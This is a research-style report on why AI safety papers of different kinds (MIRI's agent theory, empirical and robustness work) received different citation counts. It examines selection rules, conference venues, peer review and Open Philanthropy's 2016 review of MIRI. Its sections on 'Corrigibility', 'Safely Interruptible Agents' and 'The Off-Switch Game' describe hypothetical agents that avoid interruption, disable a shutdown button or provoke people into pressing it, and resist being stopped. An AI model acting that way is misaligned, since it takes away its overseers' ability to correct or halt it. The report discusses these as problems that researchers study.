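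Steinhardt's objection matters a great deal for citation comparisons. If a subject stops counting as safety research once mainstream researchers take it up, the remaining papers will have few mainstream citations by construction. Judging notability by citations from safety papers would have a similar effect, because it favours work read within the field. Steinhardt also suggested finding more papers by following citation trails to highly cited ones. This would bias the comparison in the opposite direction, because it would select papers partly for their high citation counts. Riedel had already tried this method and found it too slow.

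Counting only papers from 17 organisations can also change the trend. Riedel and Deibel found 73 technical papers from those organisations in 2019 and 50 in 2020, a drop of 32 percent. With papers from everyone else included, the totals were 92 and 82, a drop of 11 percent.

### Searching by keyword

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) selected papers for *AI safety* by search terms, regardless of why the research was done. They wrote 13 queries on subjects such as explainability, fairness and safe exploration, and tested them in Scopus, a subscription index that mainly covers peer-reviewed publications. They adjusted the queries until samples showed that 90 percent of the results were on topic, then ran them in Web of Science and Google Scholar. The search covered 1985 to 2019, and the data were retrieved on 26 January 2020. Conference papers made up 47.71 percent of the documents and journal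 articles 39.89 percent, although the six categories listed add up to 101 percent.

Juric and colleagues call the 90 percent figure "purity", meaning the share of papers found by a search that are relevant. It doesn't measure how many relevant papers the search missed. A search that returned ten papers, nine of them relevant, would be 90 percent pure even if it had missed thousands.

Tuning a search to exclude irrelevant papers favours subjects with their own vocabulary. The robustness query is "adversarial examples", a phrase that people rarely use about anything else. Interpretability also has distinctive terms, and it contributed more than any other subject to the growth that Juric and colleagues measured. Agent theory is harder to find this way. Searching for "decision theory" would bring in many economics papers, and none of the 13 queries uses that term or "logical uncertainty". The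 closest query requires "AI", "risk" and either "interruptibility" or "corrigibility".

They couldn't find a query for verification that gave clean enough results, so that subject, which Steinhardt thought Riedel was undervaluing, is missing here too.

Juric and colleagues would have missed much of the theory whatever search terms they used. They acknowledge that a considerable amount of interesting work appears only as preprints or in blogs and their comments. Their reference list includes eight of the 24 comparison papers, six of them as arXiv preprints. A search of peer-reviewed publications would probably have missed those six.

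The search could also pick up papers only loosely connected to safety. Except for privacy, the queries searched every field of a Scopus record, including the reference list, so a paper could match because it cited something with "explainable" in the title. *Expert Systems with Applications* published more of the technical articles than any other journal (249), and common keywords included decision trees (1,017 papers) and fuzzy systems (929). Juric and colleagues didn't compare citations, but an average across the papers they collected would reflect the readership of applied machine learning more than that of any of the three research types compared here.

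### The Observatory's broad category

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of CSET, studied a much larger set of papers, with about 30,000 safety articles, or roughly 2 percent of AI research. According to ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, the average safety article from 2017 to 2022 had 33 citations, about twice the average of 16 for all AI articles.

The result depends on ETO's unusually wide definition of safety research, which covers work on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. That includes adversarial examples, explainability, bias, testing and how people interact with AI systems. CSET staff labelled a sample of articles by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, and kept those that were right about at least 74 percent of the articles they selected. It used these rules to label a larger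 set of articles, trained a classifier on the labels, and ran the classifier on all the English-language AI articles in its collection.

ETO's definition is narrow on theory, although ETO calls it "broad by design". Research agendas don't normally count, and papers that mainly reframe a problem or pose questions for future work are less likely to qualify. Taken literally, these criteria would exclude MIRI's Agent Foundations agenda and also *Concrete Problems*, despite its thousands of citations.

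Agent theory is too small to change the average much in any case. Even if ETO added all 55 items on MIRI's list for 2014 to 2019 and each had 1,000 citations, the average would rise only from 33 to about 35. ETO's data is also a poor match for the 2014–2019 period. ETO found that safety research grew 315 percent between 2017 and 2022, and if that growth was steady, only about 30 percent of the articles came from 2017 to 2019.

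ETO's later update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, gives 28 citations per safety article for 2018 to 2023, while the figure for AI as a whole stayed at 16. The number of safety articles jumped in 2023, so part of the fall could come from a larger share of new articles, which have had less time to be cited. ETO warns that its classifier sometimes includes articles that don't belong, and it treats all these figures as estimates.

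A typical safety article may also have fewer citations than the average of 33. In ETO's current data, which covers 2019 to 2024, the 11,829 safety articles with American authors average 48.1 citations. The 1,643 of them that are among the most-cited 10 percent of safety articles worldwide average 235.3. These 14 percent of the American articles have about 68 percent of the citations, and the rest average about 18. A rule that included or excluded a few hundred highly cited articles could change the overall average considerably.

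The next table applies the three rules to four papers. The results are judgements based on the published criteria, and ETO's classifier might classify the papers differently. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues, isn't in the comparison set.

| Paper | Riedel and Deibel: motivation | Juric and colleagues: keywords | ETO: broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
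| Logical Induction | Yes | No: no matching query, and only on arXiv | Probably not: only indirectly about deployed systems |
| Concrete Problems in AI Safety | Yes | The title matches, but it was only on arXiv | No: research agenda |
| Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences | Yes | Possibly, through its references | Yes |
| Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples | Probably not | Yes | Yes by subject, but too early for ETO's data |

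Only the motivation rule clearly counts *Logical Induction* as safety research. Under the other two rules, a comparison between theory and experiment would include very little theory.

### Adding two papers on adversarial examples

Steinhardt also suggested that a database like Riedel's should include the first papers on adversarial examples, because they started an important line of research. Christian Szegedy, Goodfellow and their colleagues had shown that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network mislabel an image. Goodfellow, Szegedy and Jonathon Shlens then found a quick way to produce such changes. Their method shifts every pixel slightly in whichever direction increases the network's error. Each shift has little effect, but an image has so many pixels that the effects add up.

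These are probably the two papers that Toner and Acharya identified as the most cited in robustness. The table uses hypothetical citation counts to show what could happen if both were added to the empirical group. The eight papers already in the group have 60, 80, 100, 140, 180, 260, 380 and 2,000 citations, and the two added papers have 8,000 each.

| | Eight empirical papers | With the two papers added |
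|---|---|---|
| Total citations | 3,200 | 19,200 |
| Mean | 400 | 1,920 |
| Median | 160 | 220 |

Suppose the agent-theory papers had a mean of 100 citations and a median of 80. Including the two papers would raise the experiments' mean from four times the theory papers' mean to about 19 times, and their median from twice the theory papers' median to 2.75 times. A researcher could report either change as the effect of including them.

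The same arithmetic would apply to real citation counts. The new mean is 80 percent of the old one plus a tenth of the two added papers' combined citations, so it keeps rising as those papers are cited more. If both have more citations than six of the original eight, the median moves to the midpoint between the fifth and sixth of those eight, counting up from the least cited, whether the added papers have 3,000 citations or 30,000.

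Comparing medians is less reliable when the rule for what counts as safety research includes a whole popular subject, because many highly cited papers are added at once. If four more robustness papers with over 2,000 citations each were included, the median of all 14 would be 1,190, more than seven times the original.

Adding the two papers, which both appeared at ICLR, would also raise the share of empirical papers published in a mainstream main track from three in eight to five in ten. Citations from their authors would no longer count as mainstream, and those authors include Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who has written many well-known machine learning papers. However, the first version of Szegedy's paper went on arXiv in December 2013, just before the period this report covers.

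A fair test would expand the theoretical group as well as the empirical one. If robustness papers count because they turned out to be relevant to safety, mainstream theory that turned out to be relevant should count too. Candidates include the Thompson sampling paper that won a prize at UAI in 2016 and academic work on decision theory or bounded rationality. Some of that work could have far more readers than anything MIRI published, which would narrow the gap again.

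Riedel and Deibel's library would allow a fairer test because it has separate tags for papers they found ambiguous and for some they rejected. Someone could sort these papers by research type, fill in any missing citation counts, and calculate the medians with and without them. The rejected papers would be an incomplete sample because they came from existing reviews and bibliographies. But if agent theory had the lowest median both times, the choice of papers probably wouldn't explain why it ranked last, even if it explained much of the size of the gap.

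## Did the choice of venue cause the difference?

Venue probably explains part of any citation gap between agent theory and the other two types of research, but not most of a large gap. The closest estimate comes from language processing, where publishing at a general machine learning conference seems to roughly double a paper's citations. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* has thousands of citations, though it never appeared at a conference.

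There are at least five other explanations, and each makes its own prediction.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Venue | Similar papers get more citations at a mainstream conference than elsewhere |
| Framing | Among mathematical papers at one venue, those about learning systems get more citations than those about idealized agents |
| Method | Experiments get more citations than proofs about the same problem at the same venue |
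| Authors' standing | Papers from well-known people or laboratories get many citations wherever they appear |
| Reusable code or environments | Papers that supply something to run get more citations, mostly for their methods |
| Size of the field | The gap shrinks after dividing each paper's citations by the number of papers on its subject |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and they often apply to the same papers. An OpenAI experiment on reinforcement learning, for example, has advantages in method, standing and field size before any reviewer sees it. Comparing pairs of similar papers can rule out some explanations for a particular gap, though every pair below differs in more than one way.

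### Two papers from UAI 2016

*Safely Interruptible Agents* and *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* appeared at the same conference in the same year, and both consist mainly of proofs, so neither venue nor method could explain a difference in their citations.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that gets a larger reward for carrying boxes in from outdoors than for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to change its task.

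Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a running estimate of the reward each action leads to. Q-learning updates the estimate using the best action available next, even if a person then makes the robot do something else. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes next, so interruptions lower its estimate for going outdoors. The proof for Q-learning requires that the button not work every time at first, so that the robot can explore enough.

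The other paper, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016), is further from anything people run. It studies agents that predict one another, which leads to circular questions. It uses a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about what a program is likely to output, even if the program consults the oracle. For example, a program could ask the oracle which of two outputs it is more likely to give, then give the other one. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random, which makes the two outputs equally likely. No program can compute such an oracle exactly, but a program can approximate it ever more closely.

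The two papers differ less in framing than their labels suggest. Leike and his co-authors mostly use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning and include a dictionary for game theorists. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a result about an ideal agent that no computer could run. If Orseau and Armstrong's paper has many more citations, its results about algorithms already in use are a more likely reason than its wording.

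Other differences between the papers could matter as much. Orseau worked at Google DeepMind, and newspapers reported on the paper as Google's "big red button". According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), a longer successor to the other paper, the 2016 version did not state or prove its solution fully correctly. Anyone trying to extend the result might have had to repair it first.

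None of the citation figures given earlier is for either paper, but Riedel and Deibel's spreadsheet should have both counts.

### Two treatments of the shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* and *The Off-Switch Game* are both about how to build an agent that lets people switch it off. *Corrigibility* appeared at an AAAI workshop, and *The Off-Switch Game* appeared in the main programme of IJCAI.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) uses a model with three steps: the agent acts, its programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The obvious approach is to reward the agent for its normal work if nobody presses the button and for shutting down if somebody does, but the size of the second reward is hard to choose.

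To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose that normal work is worth 10 to the agent, there is a 50 percent chance that the programmers will press the button, and interfering with the button reduces the agent's payoff by 1.

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Disable the button | Get someone to press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 16 | 13 | 9 | 15 |

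If the reward is 4, the agent does best by disabling the button. If the reward is 16, it does best by getting itself shut down, perhaps by behaving badly enough to alarm people. It leaves the button alone only when the two rewards match. But an agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button also has no reason to repair it if it breaks.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, make the robot unsure what the human wants. Its incentive to wait for the human's decision, instead of carrying out its plan at once or switching itself off, is

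Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where *U* is the plan's value to the human, π(*U*) is the chance that she lets it go ahead, and E means the average over the robot's beliefs. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the robot's best alternative.

For example, the robot may think its plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. A rational human would allow the good plan and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 6 and Δ, the gain over acting at once, is 4. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1 and the robot would do better to bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't give an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

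The two teams disagree about whether uncertainty about its goal is enough to make an agent let people stop it. Soares and his co-authors had already argued that it wouldn't be. An agent told to maximise people's satisfaction, but unsure what satisfies them, might study which drugs work best and resist anyone who tried to stop it. Carey (2018) partly supported this view in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* by showing that mistakes in the programmed reward can remove the robot's incentive to obey.

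If *The Off-Switch Game* has more citations, the conference could be the reason, but so could its Berkeley authors or the solution it offers to a problem that *Corrigibility* leaves open. Its game is also easy to modify, which could lead to more citations. For example, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) changes the game so that it begins with a random draw of how good the robot's action is, which only the human sees.

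IJCAI papers don't usually attract much attention either. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025), which compares leading AI conferences, describes citation levels as uniformly low at IJCAI and high at NeurIPS and ICLR. People working on shutdown found *Corrigibility* even though it appeared at a workshop. *Safely Interruptible Agents* and *The Off-Switch Game* both cite it, and Nayebi took a formal definition from it more than ten years later. These citations all come from people already interested in the problem, so they don't show whether the paper reached mainstream readers.

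### Was a mainstream conference necessary?

*Concrete Problems* and *AI Safety Gridworlds* appeared only on arXiv. *Concrete Problems* still had 3,661 Google Scholar citations by August 2025, so a paper could be widely cited without appearing in a conference's main track. It also received at least one mainstream citation, from Fu and colleagues at ICLR. It might have had more citations, including mainstream ones, if NIPS had published it.

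No comparable citation count is available for *Gridworlds*, which was also a preprint but otherwise had little in common with *Concrete Problems*. It came out of DeepMind about a year and a half later and supplied working code instead of a research agenda. A high count would suggest that reusable environments can attract users without a conference publication, while a low one would suggest that *Concrete Problems* was unusual among preprints.

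*Logical Induction* is a closer comparison because it also went on arXiv in 2016 and stayed there. It probably has far fewer citations than *Concrete Problems*, and venue can't be the direct cause of that gap. Framing, the authors' standing and the number of people able to use each paper could all have contributed. But venue may matter more for some authors than others. A preprint from OpenAI and Google researchers gets noticed without a conference, whereas a MIRI preprint might have had to appear at NeurIPS to reach the same people.

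### Why conference papers might have more citations anyway

Because researchers choose where to submit and reviewers choose what to accept, a conference can look influential even if publishing there doesn't increase a paper's citations.

Suppose 100 papers on learning systems will each get 100 citations and 100 agent-theory papers will each get 10, wherever they appear. A mainstream conference publishes 40 of the first group and none of the second. Its papers average 100 citations and the other 160 average about 44, even though the venue had no effect on any paper's citations.

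Authors contribute to this pattern by sending work to the people most likely to understand it, as MIRI researchers did with the AGI conference. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* points out that researchers who expect few citations may also choose a less competitive conference to improve their chances of acceptance. Reviewers contribute by rejecting papers outside their field, sometimes because they can't judge them.

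Raw differences in citation rates are hard to interpret. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) reports a sharp divide between the citation rates of accepted and rejected ICLR 2020 submissions and attributes it to exposure at the conference. Exposure may well have contributed, but the accepted papers also had better reviews and may have been on more popular subjects.

### How much of acceptance is luck?

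Selection would be less of a worry if reviewers' decisions were mostly luck, because accepted and rejected papers would then be similar. Two experiments at NeurIPS suggest that luck matters a good deal for borderline papers.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 programme, sent about a tenth of its 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26 percent. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

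*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger experiment from 2021, in which two committees reviewed the same 882 papers. They disagreed on 203 of them, or 23 percent, compared with an expected 35 percent for random decisions. About half of the list of accepted papers would again have changed with a different committee. At that rate, another committee might have rejected two of the four NeurIPS papers in the comparison set.

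But this kind of luck is a poor explanation for the absence of agent theory. Both committees came from the same pool of reviewers. If nearly everyone in the pool considered a subject out of scope, both committees would reject it, and their decisions would count as agreement in the experiment. Cortes and Lawrence point out more generally that committees can be consistent and still be wrong.

Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations about seven years later was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers that could be traced, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

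Among accepted papers, the best predictor of citations was the reviewers' confidence in their own judgement, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that confidence reflects clear writing. It could also reflect the size of the field, because the lowest point on the confidence scale covers papers outside the reviewer's area. Papers on popular subjects would get more confident reviewers and, later, more citations.

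An unusual paper may get one enthusiastic reviewer and several unconvinced ones, as seems likely for agent theory papers at NeurIPS. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) tests whether such papers do better than expected, using 10,625 submissions that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024. Wang ranked them by several rules to see which would have picked the most-cited papers for a limited number of extra places.

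With extra places equal to 10 percent of the year's accepted papers, picking by average score beat picking by a lone supporter's enthusiasm by 7.75 citation percentile points. Picking by enthusiasm did about as well as a lottery. This is some evidence that reviewers don't regularly outvote the one person who has spotted an influential paper. But Wang could verify citations for only 69.8 percent of the rejected papers, and a good paper in a tiny field would count as a failure by this measure.

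Authors' standing can also affect whether a paper is accepted. Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, studied 10,416 ICLR submissions from 2019 to 2025 with scores close to the acceptance threshold. At the same scores, the acceptance rate was 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower for papers with no author from a top-25 computer science institution. The gap was 3.4 points when an earlier preprint had revealed the authors' names and 0.2 points when none had. With a 3.4-point gap, an unfamiliar organisation would lose three or four papers in every hundred borderline submissions, far too few to keep a whole subject out.

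### How large are the effects?

*The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) provides the best estimate of how much a venue adds to a paper's citations. Jurgens started with about 63,000 papers on language processing from 2010 to 2026 and compared similar papers at different venues. He estimated that a paper would receive 75 to 118 percent more citations at a general machine learning conference such as NeurIPS than at a specialist language conference.

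That is a large effect, but it has limits as an explanation. If one paper had ten times as many citations as another, removing a venue advantage of this size would still leave a roughly fivefold gap. Matching can also miss differences in quality that reviewers noticed. The estimate is for a subject that many people at NeurIPS already worked on, so an agent-theory paper might have gained much less from appearing there.

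*Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?* (2024) suggests that venue has a smaller effect. In its analysis, a paper's early citations predict its later ones far better than its venue does, and the effect of venue is small and varies from year to year. However, publishing at a prominent conference may increase early citations, in which case controlling for them would hide part of the venue's effect.

Posting a preprint early is unlikely to make much difference to whether a paper is accepted. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used 10,297 ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2022 and matched 1,486 that were on arXiv before the review deadline with similar ones that weren't. The estimated effect on acceptance was under 4 percentage points in seven of nine versions of the analysis, and statistically insignificant in four. Their method assumes that early posting doesn't change a paper's later citations,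 so it can't test for that effect.

*The effect of 'Open Access' upon citation impact* compares physics articles from 1996 to 1999 and attributes the citation advantage of those on arXiv mainly to their being available about six months earlier. Such a head start would hardly show in the citation counts of papers that have been out for years.

Estimates for sharing code vary more:

- In *Position* (2026), papers with public code at five leading conferences average more than twice as many citations as papers without it, but the comparison doesn't adjust for other differences.
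- In *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (2023), the median for NeurIPS papers from 2016 to 2021 is at least as high with code as without it in every year.
- *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026), a study of a Brazilian AI conference, cites an estimate of about 20 percent more citations after researchers create a public code repository. That estimate comes from matching similar papers.
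- Colavizza, Cadwallader and colleagues (2024), in *An analysis of the effects of sharing research data, code, and preprints*, used a broad set of controls and found no significant advantage for code, though sharing data went with 4.3 percent more citations.

The advantage of releasing code shrinks in more careful comparisons, so code alone probably can't explain a severalfold gap. But these studies measure only code, so they don't cover other reusable contributions, such as the list in *Concrete Problems* or the game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

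### Which study could measure the effect of venue?

The 2021 NeurIPS experiment could already provide a good test of whether venue affects citations. The organisers randomly chose some papers for review by two committees and accepted almost every one that either committee liked, so about 34 percent of them got in, compared with the 23 percent that a single committee would have accepted on average. Because the choice was random, any later difference in average citations between these papers and the rest should come from the extra acceptances.

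The difference would be hard to detect. Even if acceptance doubled a paper's citations, the extra places would raise the group's average by only about a tenth, and a few very highly cited papers could hide that increase. The organisers would also have to do the analysis themselves, since they restricted access to the data.

Someone could measure the effect by comparing safety papers that ICLR narrowly accepted with ones it narrowly rejected. ICLR publishes its rejected submissions and their scores, which NeurIPS generally doesn't. The study could follow Ibrahim and his co-authors, who kept papers within half a standard deviation of the score at which acceptance was as likely as rejection. Acceptance rates within that range still varied from about 12 to 86 percent, so a study of venue would also need to compare papers with nearly equal scores.

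Rejected papers are often published elsewhere, which would weaken the contrast between accepted and rejected papers. Of the 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence traced, 427 appeared at other venues, including 61 at ICML, ICLR or a later NeurIPS. The study would therefore measure the effect of acceptance at the first attempt, and only for borderline papers.

Ibrahim and colleagues' band of borderline submissions also has too few papers from the right years. In the 2026 count of main-track papers, 4.2 percent were on safety overall, but only 0.3 percent in 2019. If the band had the same shares, about 440 of its 10,416 submissions would be on safety, most of them recent, and about five would be on agent foundations. The band has 395 papers from 2019, and only about one of them would be on safety. For agent theory before 2020, a list of what MIRI's researchers submitted, and where, would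 be more useful, because it would show whether mainstream reviewers ever had the chance to reject that work.

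## Did mainstream researchers overlook the theoretical work, or read it and set it aside?

Mainstream researchers probably did both. Most machine learning researchers seem never to have come across agent theory, and most of the few outsiders known to have read it closely doubted that it would make AI safer. But the best-documented reading involved only about a dozen people, and the outside academics among them reviewed none of the eight agent-theory papers in the comparison set.

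Citation counts can't show whether researchers overlooked a paper or read it and set it aside. Suppose 10,000 researchers could have used a paper. It gets 100 citations if 200 of them read it and half of those cite it, but also if 5,000 read it and 2 percent of those cite it. Telling the two cases apart requires asking researchers what they thought after reading it.

### Open Philanthropy's 2016 review

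Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, did this before deciding how much money to give MIRI. At its request, MIRI sent five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it thought particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy lists them on its grant page:

- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, on software that reasons about its own proofs
- *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy
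- *Inductive Coherence*, on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements
- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, on predicting the results of ever longer computations
- the result that became *Logical Induction*, which nobody had yet written up

Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each of the first four papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student, although its counts of external reviews for each paper add up to seven. No outsider reviewed the logical induction result, because MIRI had asked for confidentiality. Christiano assessed it with Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy and spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's agenda.

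The external reviewers answered questions about novelty, correctness, clarity and significance, and estimated how long someone else would need to get similar results. The advisors judged whether each paper dealt with a real obstacle to safe AI, and how promising it was compared with other safety research.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, tentatively, that its agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. It reported that its advisors considered the reviewed work, taken together, roughly what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

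Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years but gave it $500,000 for one year. MIRI (2016) still called this the largest grant it had received to date.

### What the reviewers wrote

Open Philanthropy published some of the reviews in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). Before the reviews were written, MIRI's director, Nate Soares, estimated how likely the external reviewers were to call each paper good. His forecasts are in an appendix to his *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016).

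| Paper | Forecast of "good" | Published external reviews | Published advisors' reviews, on value for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL | 10% | One, very favourable | One "fairly typical", one "less promising than usual" |
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | Two, neither impressed | One, between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual" |
| Asymptotic Convergence | 8% | Two, both unfavourable | One, with the same verdict |

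Fallenstein and Kumar's paper did best, although Soares had expected little of it. It is about a program that installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. Each new version must be able to check its successor in the same way. Gödel's theorems make this difficult, because a consistent logical system of the kind used for such proofs can't prove its own consistency.

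In Fallenstein and Kumar's solution, each generation makes slightly weaker assumptions than the one before. A program that assumes *n* + 1 infinite sets of a certain enormous size exist can trust proofs that need only *n* of them. A program that starts with ten can approve a successor with nine, which can approve one with eight. They implemented this in HOL, a logic for which software can check every step of a proof.

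The external reviewer found the paper exceptionally well written and thought that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, but noted that nobody had yet tried the method on a real self-updating program. The clearest case of someone reading agent theory, admiring it and setting it aside is an advisor who called the paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew of. The advisor still felt "really unexcited" about it as safety research, because they expected future AI to rely on rules of thumb more than proofs.

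The reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* questioned its usefulness more than its correctness. One, who worked on a related subject, complained that the algorithm's running time grows double-exponentially. If it took 2^(2^*n*) steps, it would need about 4 billion steps for *n* = 5 and a 309-digit number of steps for *n* = 10. Someone who had to decide early also couldn't know how close the current estimate was to the final one.

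*Asymptotic Convergence* had the worst reception. One external reviewer found gaps in the main proof and thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks, then write them up correctly in another month or two. The other thought a competent graduate student would need only a day or two. Soares agreed with nearly all of the second review. He also accepted that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications.

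### Did the reviewers understand the papers?

A year later, Dewey (2017) argued in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* that the lack of enthusiasm was evidence against the research. He would have expected more AI researchers to support it if it were good basic science or applied to systems like those of the time. He gave a 10 percent chance that the work, if it reached maturity, would significantly help people build safe AI. His reasons for this estimate included the lack of supporters and his higher hopes for training AI to reason from human examples and feedback.

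Dewey accepted that MIRI's position outside academia and its unusual writing style put some people off, but he didn't think this explained the whole reaction. The reviewers had mostly described the papers' questions and conclusions accurately, and some had praised Fallenstein and Kumar's work. If the reviewers had been reacting to MIRI's reputation, he would have expected vaguer and more uniformly dismissive reviews. He put even more weight on the advisors, whom he knew well and who took AI risk seriously.

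The reviews mostly support him, but there were misunderstandings. One reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* asked why MIRI hadn't used a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with good records. Soares replied that the paper includes an example designed to make that method fail, in which a single coin toss decides every result in a long batch and the results appear only when the batch ends. If one toss produces a million heads, a forecaster who always says heads seems to have been right a million times. The method then gives that forecaster far too much weight, even though the correct forecast for the next batch is still 50 percent.

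The two external reviewers also disagreed about earlier research. One listed nine papers and theses on learning from delayed feedback and said some of the results already covered unbounded delays. The other thought no earlier paper had considered unbounded delays.

In a later forum discussion, Soares said that a summary Dewey wrote partway through the investigation had revealed many misunderstandings of the ideas, which Soares blamed on his own explanations. A critic in the same discussion found it hard to imagine MIRI getting a fairer hearing, and thought that if it couldn't convince Dewey, it had little chance with the wider field.

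Soares's forecasts can be read either way. MIRI had warned that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion, whether or not it had made progress. If that was right, the poor reviews are weak evidence about the research. But since MIRI expected qualified readers to be unimpressed, it can hardly blame its lack of citations on low visibility alone.

### Ideas from MIRI that did spread

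Dewey's other argument is that MIRI's reputation can't have been enough to keep researchers away from everything it proposed. Researchers at CHAI took up value specification (getting an AI system to pursue what people want) and corrigibility, both of which MIRI had promoted, and CHAI's founder, Stuart Russell, made value specification a central theme of his work.

This is useful evidence because the comparison set can't separate the effect of agent theory from the effect of MIRI itself. But CHAI changed more than the topic, since *The Off-Switch Game*, for example, also had Berkeley authors and a machine learning framing. Logical uncertainty might have done better if a group like CHAI had restated it for machine learning, although no such group seems to have wanted to.

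Dewey offered a counterexample to his own argument. He was "pretty sure" that MIRI's decision theory was a significant step forward for philosophy, yet few philosophers supported it. The theory deals with, among other things, how an agent should choose when an exact copy of it faces the same choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, the agent might reason that if it cooperates, its copy will too.

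He attributed the philosophers' lack of interest to social dynamics and poor communication, an explanation he rejected for AI researchers. His main reason for treating the two groups differently was that a few philosophers who had seriously evaluated the decision theory thought well of it. He knew of no similar group of AI researchers who supported the rest of the agenda.

That is a reasonable distinction, but it depends on private conversations with very few people. It also shows that good theory can go without supporters for years in the field best placed to judge it. The counterexample also doesn't show that the decision theory would help AI researchers. Dewey counted it as part of the agenda he gave a 10 percent chance, so he could think it was good philosophy and still doubt its use for safety.

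### Replies to Dewey

One commenter, who had spent four years in machine learning, thought Dewey could learn very little from the AI community's reaction because MIRI's work was "just not on people's radar". This is the most direct statement that the work was overlooked, though it is one person's impression. It is compatible with Dewey's evidence, which came mostly from people Open Philanthropy had asked to read the papers. The commenter was also rather pessimistic about how useful theory would be.

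In his reply to Dewey, Soares defended the research as basic science, comparing it with the work of Turing, Shannon and Bayes. Bayes's rule for updating beliefs on new evidence helps people design and justify machine learning methods, and Soares expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to help in a similar way. He didn't expect each theoretical problem to match a specific way an AI system could fail.

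He also gave an example of how an early design choice can cause trouble for decades. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. Programs that get the length wrong can overwrite other data, which is still a major source of security holes.

Soares explained that MIRI started from ideal methods that no computer could run and worked towards practical ones. On this view, an algorithm with a double-exponential running time was progress because a computer could at least run it in principle. Soares and the reviewer who complained about the running time agreed on the facts but judged the paper by different standards.

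Dewey was sympathetic to basic science but wanted some sign that this kind of research could work. He knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI, the best-known such description, had at most inspired a couple of accomplished researchers. Soares replied that AIXI had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field was already using.

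Another commenter suggested that such theory could be useful without describing a whole system. Programmers, for example, use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, to specify that a program waiting for a file will eventually get it. The specification leaves out most of the software but helps prevent a common kind of failure.

If Soares was right, machine learning researchers couldn't use the papers yet, so even those who had read and understood them would have had little reason to cite them by 2019. The small number of citations would then reflect how little use the theory was to them at the time, and would be a poor measure of its long-term value.

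### Why MIRI published as it did

MIRI deliberately chose problems that other computer scientists were unlikely to work on. Soares thought it could contribute most on problems where established methods didn't fit, which he described as "often an awkward fit for academia". He expected the machine learning community to make progress on more conventional problems without MIRI's help.

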